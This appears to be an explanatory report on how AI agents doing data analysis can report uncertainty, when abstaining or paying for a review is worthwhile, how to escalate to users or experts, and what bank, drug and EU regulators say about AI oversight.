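The IPCC uses two scales to report uncertainty, both defined in its 2010 guidance note for authors. On the likelihood scale, which gives the probability of a finding, "very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, and "about as likely as not" 33% to 66%. The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, and depends on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. The IPCC warns authors not to read confidence levels as probabilities.

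The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, which US intelligence analysts follow, divides probabilities into seven bands, including "likely" (55% to 80%) and "very likely" (80% to 95%). An 85% chance is therefore "very likely" in an intelligence report but only "likely" in an IPCC report, and a 60% chance is "likely" only in the intelligence report. These differences are another reason to print the number beside the word.

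The directive also forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Under it, analysts should explain what would follow if an assumption proved wrong, as the fourth paragraph of the better report does.

Metrologists, who study measurement, express uncertainty as a number with a unit. Following their international guide, the GUM, they combine all the components into one standard uncertainty and multiply it by a coverage factor, often 2, to get an interval. The planner's result would read "2.1 minutes ± 0.9 minutes, coverage factor 2". Some components come from repeated measurements and others from outside information, such as a clock's certificate. But the GUM says that measures of uncertainty are not meant to account for blunders in recording or analysing data, and such blunders are most of what makes an agent's run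 unreliable.

| Convention | Statistical uncertainty | Analytic-choice uncertainty | Run reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC likelihood | Yes, as a probability range | Only if the authors include it in their judgement | Only if the authors include it |
| IPCC confidence | Not as a number | Roughly, through agreement | Roughly, through quality of evidence |
| Intelligence terms | Within the probability of the event | Within the probability, or as a stated assumption | Roughly, as a separate confidence level |
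| Metrology | Yes, as an interval | Partly | No |

Metrology gets a "partly" because its vocabulary includes the term "definitional uncertainty" for doubt that arises when a quantity isn't defined in enough detail. The agents that disagreed about whether trading volume meant shares or dollars had this problem.

The IPCC's confidence scale needs particular care when applied to agents, because repeated runs of one model can agree on the same mistake. An agent's report could therefore give the number with a metrology-style interval, state any conclusion drawn from it with a likelihood word and a percentage, and give the reliability of its runs as a count, such as "32 of 40".

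### The risk–coverage curve

Sometimes the best report contains no answer. Abstaining reduces the number of wrong answers but also withholds some correct ones, and the risk–coverage curve shows how many. Coverage here means the share of questions the agent answers, not the share of intervals that contain the true value. Risk is the share of the agent's answers that are wrong.

Suppose 20 of 100 test results are wrong. The agent gives each result a confidence score, and the user accepts only those above a threshold. A person redoes the rest correctly for $600 each, and each wrong result the user accepts costs $5,000.

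| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Wrong answers accepted | Risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20 | 20% | $100,000 |
| 60% | 80% | 11 | 14% | $67,000 |
| 80% | 50% | 4 | 8% | $50,000 |
| 95% | 20% | 1 | 5% | $53,000 |

The curve plots risk against coverage. With these scores, risk falls from 20% to 5% as the user sets a stricter threshold. With random scores, risk would stay near 20% at every threshold, so abstaining would only make the agent less useful. Discrimination therefore matters more here than calibration. Rabanser and colleagues also say that users can set a reliable threshold for acceptance when scores separate successes from failures.

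Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% reduces the risk of error but costs $3,000 more overall. It prevents three wrong answers, which saves $15,000, but a person has to redo another 30 results, which costs $18,000. The agent should answer when the probability of an error times the cost of an error is less than the cost of abstaining. Here an error costs $5,000 and abstaining costs $600, so the agent should answer when the probability of an error is below 600/5,000 = 12%.

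The curve is only as reliable as the test results used to draw it. Four errors among 50 accepted answers are compatible with a true risk from about 3% to 19%. A threshold chosen because it did best on these 100 results will tend to do a little worse on the next 100, so a careful user would check it on new results.

A report that gives the risk (the error rate on the questions the agent answered) should also give the coverage (the share of questions it answered). An agent that declines every question makes no mistakes, and one that answers only the easy questions can have a low error rate while leaving the user with all the hard ones.

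### When a review is worth its cost

Between accepting a result and rejecting it, the user can pay somebody to check it. A review is worth paying for if

p × d × L > C,

where p is the probability that the result is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer detects the error, L is the loss if nobody does, and C is the cost of the review. Suppose the council will spend $20,000 on the strength of the planner's result and would waste all of it if the result is wrong. With a 10% chance of an error and a reviewer who catches 70% of errors, the review is worth

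0.1 × 0.7 × $20,000 = $1,400.

The review costs $800, so the planner should pay for it. At these prices, a review isn't worthwhile if the probability of an error is below 800/(0.7 × 20,000) ≈ 5.7%.

The result depends heavily on p, and the agent's own estimate is a poor source for it. If the agent says it is 98% sure, the review appears to be worth only $280, and the planner skips it. It is safer to estimate p from the agent's record on similar tasks.

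If the reviewer wrongly flags 30% of sound results, as Luo and colleagues' AI reviewer did, and each false alarm costs $1,000 to clear up, false alarms add 0.9 × 0.3 × $1,000 = $270 to the cost. The review is still worth paying for, but its net benefit falls to just over $300.

A second review is usually worth less. If the first reviewer finds nothing, the probability of an error falls from 10% to 0.03/0.93 ≈ 3.2%. A second reviewer who independently catches 70% of the remaining errors is then worth about $450, which is less than the $800 fee. The second review is worth even less if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. For the same reason, quick checks should come first. A row count that catches only one error in ten is worth $200 here and takes a minute.

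The formula also assumes that finding the error changes what happens. If the council has already signed the contract, even a perfect review saves nothing. Lin and colleagues make a similar point about monitoring an agent during a run. They consider the chance of failure less important than whether stepping in now would change the outcome.

Expected losses are a bad guide when one error could be ruinous. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety violations as hard limits and keep them out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues say an agent's autonomy should depend on the cost, risk and reversibility of the action, and should grow only as auditable evidence of reliability accumulates. They also want a check against independent measurements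 that the agent doesn't control before any action with serious consequences. An agent that helps decide drug doses would need a review every time, whatever the formula's result.

### Asking the user, reporting a gap or calling an expert

An agent that stops without an answer should say what would allow it to continue, and who could provide it.

If a request has more than one meaning, the agent should ask the user which one they intend. In the earlier example, the average journey became 2.1 minutes faster, while the average passenger's journey became 3.4 minutes faster. Only the planner knows which figure the council cares about. The agent should ask before the analysis if possible, and explain the difference in plain words. If the planner doesn't reply, the agent can report both figures and label them.

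Asking about preferences or getting an expert opinion will not replace missing data. The agent that received half of a table and reported "total revenue" of $32,000 should have written that the rows it received add up to $32,000, that the rest did not arrive, and that the total is unknown. This partial answer is still useful, and the user can see from it what to request.

If the data are available but using them takes specialist judgement, the agent should pass the task to an expert. Kuznetsov and colleagues want agents in the Earth sciences to stop and contact the person responsible for a dataset when its documentation doesn't cover what they need to know. At present, that could happen constantly. They cite a survey of 4,041 papers describing datasets, only 8% of which mentioned how far the data could be generalised. They propose that data providers answer the recurring questions once, in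 a form that every agent can read, so that agents rarely need to contact anyone.

Sending a question to the wrong person can be worse than not sending it. If the agent asks a planner to choose between two formulas for the standard error, the planner will probably pick one at random, and the agent will then report the choice as the user's decision. A good handover to an expert includes the question, the data, the steps so far and the exact point of doubt, so that the expert doesn't have to reconstruct what the agent did.

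### Proposals from researchers

Bertran and colleagues want every analysis by an AI system to come with its prompts and the results of alternative analyses. They consider disclosing prompts as important as sharing code and data. Naming the model is not enough, because their auditor rejected 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs with a neutral prompt and 48% with the most strongly confirmation-seeking prompt. They also suggest running agents on a published specification to see how much of the agents' disagreement comes from gaps in the specification.

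*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, published in July 2026, is a two-year roadmap by researchers who want to connect automated laboratories. Its new milestones include a benchmark for reproducibility, and verification and validation throughout an experiment, both due in the first year. The milestones are voluntary commitments for a research community to adopt. The group may miss these dates. A year after setting 14 milestones in an earlier roadmap, the researchers rated none as fully achieved, six as partly achieved, seven as open and one as reframed.

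### Bank supervisors

US bank supervisors have long experience with wrong models, but their main guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote as too new and fast-changing. The guidance, issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced a text from 2011. It is not enforceable and mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

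The guidance still applies to traditional statistical models. If an agent writes the code for a credit-scoring regression, the guidance presumably covers the regression even though it doesn't cover the agent.

Much of its advice would suit agents too. When a bank has to use a model before validation is complete, the guidance recommends telling the people affected about the model's limitations, restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. It also calls for "effective challenge", which means critical review by people with the expertise to find problems, the independence to stay objective and the influence to get the problems fixed. An AI reviewer might supply the expertise, but the bank would still have to give somebody the authority to act on the findings.

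*Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, includes an announcement that the agencies would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. On 4 November the OCC published a separate framework for its examiners that does cover agents. Its title uses "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use for "artificial intelligence" under an executive order (FDA, 2026).

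The framework from OCC (2026) bases the strength of controls on the consequences of a failure rather than on how advanced the system is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of the framework, distinguishes two kinds of human control. A person may approve each output before anyone uses it, or watch the system with the practical ability to intervene. A bank may also write down in advance which circumstances require human review or suspension. According to the summary, the framework creates no enforceable requirements for banks.

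Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group for state bank supervisors has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

### Drug regulators and the EU AI Act

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a way to judge AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, does not cover drug discovery. A company first defines the question and the model's role in answering it. It then assesses the risk, plans and carries out tests, documents the results, and decides whether the model is adequate for that role.

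The draft assesses risk by how much the decision depends on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. Suppose a model checks how full each drug vial is. If the factory also measures a sample of vials by another method, the decision depends less on the model, so the company can justify testing the model less. The planner can reason the same way, because a separate count from the ticket machines makes a mistake in the agent's run less dangerous.

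The text is a draft, so it does not bind anyone. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, July 2026) reported that turnover among the agency's leaders had made it uncertain how quickly its AI strategy would advance.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The systems must keep logs automatically. Their instructions must state how accurate they are and which foreseeable circumstances may reduce that accuracy. The people who oversee them must be able to understand their limits, resist the tendency to rely on them too much, and override their output. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and an agent that compares bus journey times would probably not count as high-risk.

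Under the original text, most of the high-risk rules would start to apply on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. Providers should therefore take the dates from the current consolidated text rather than from older summaries.
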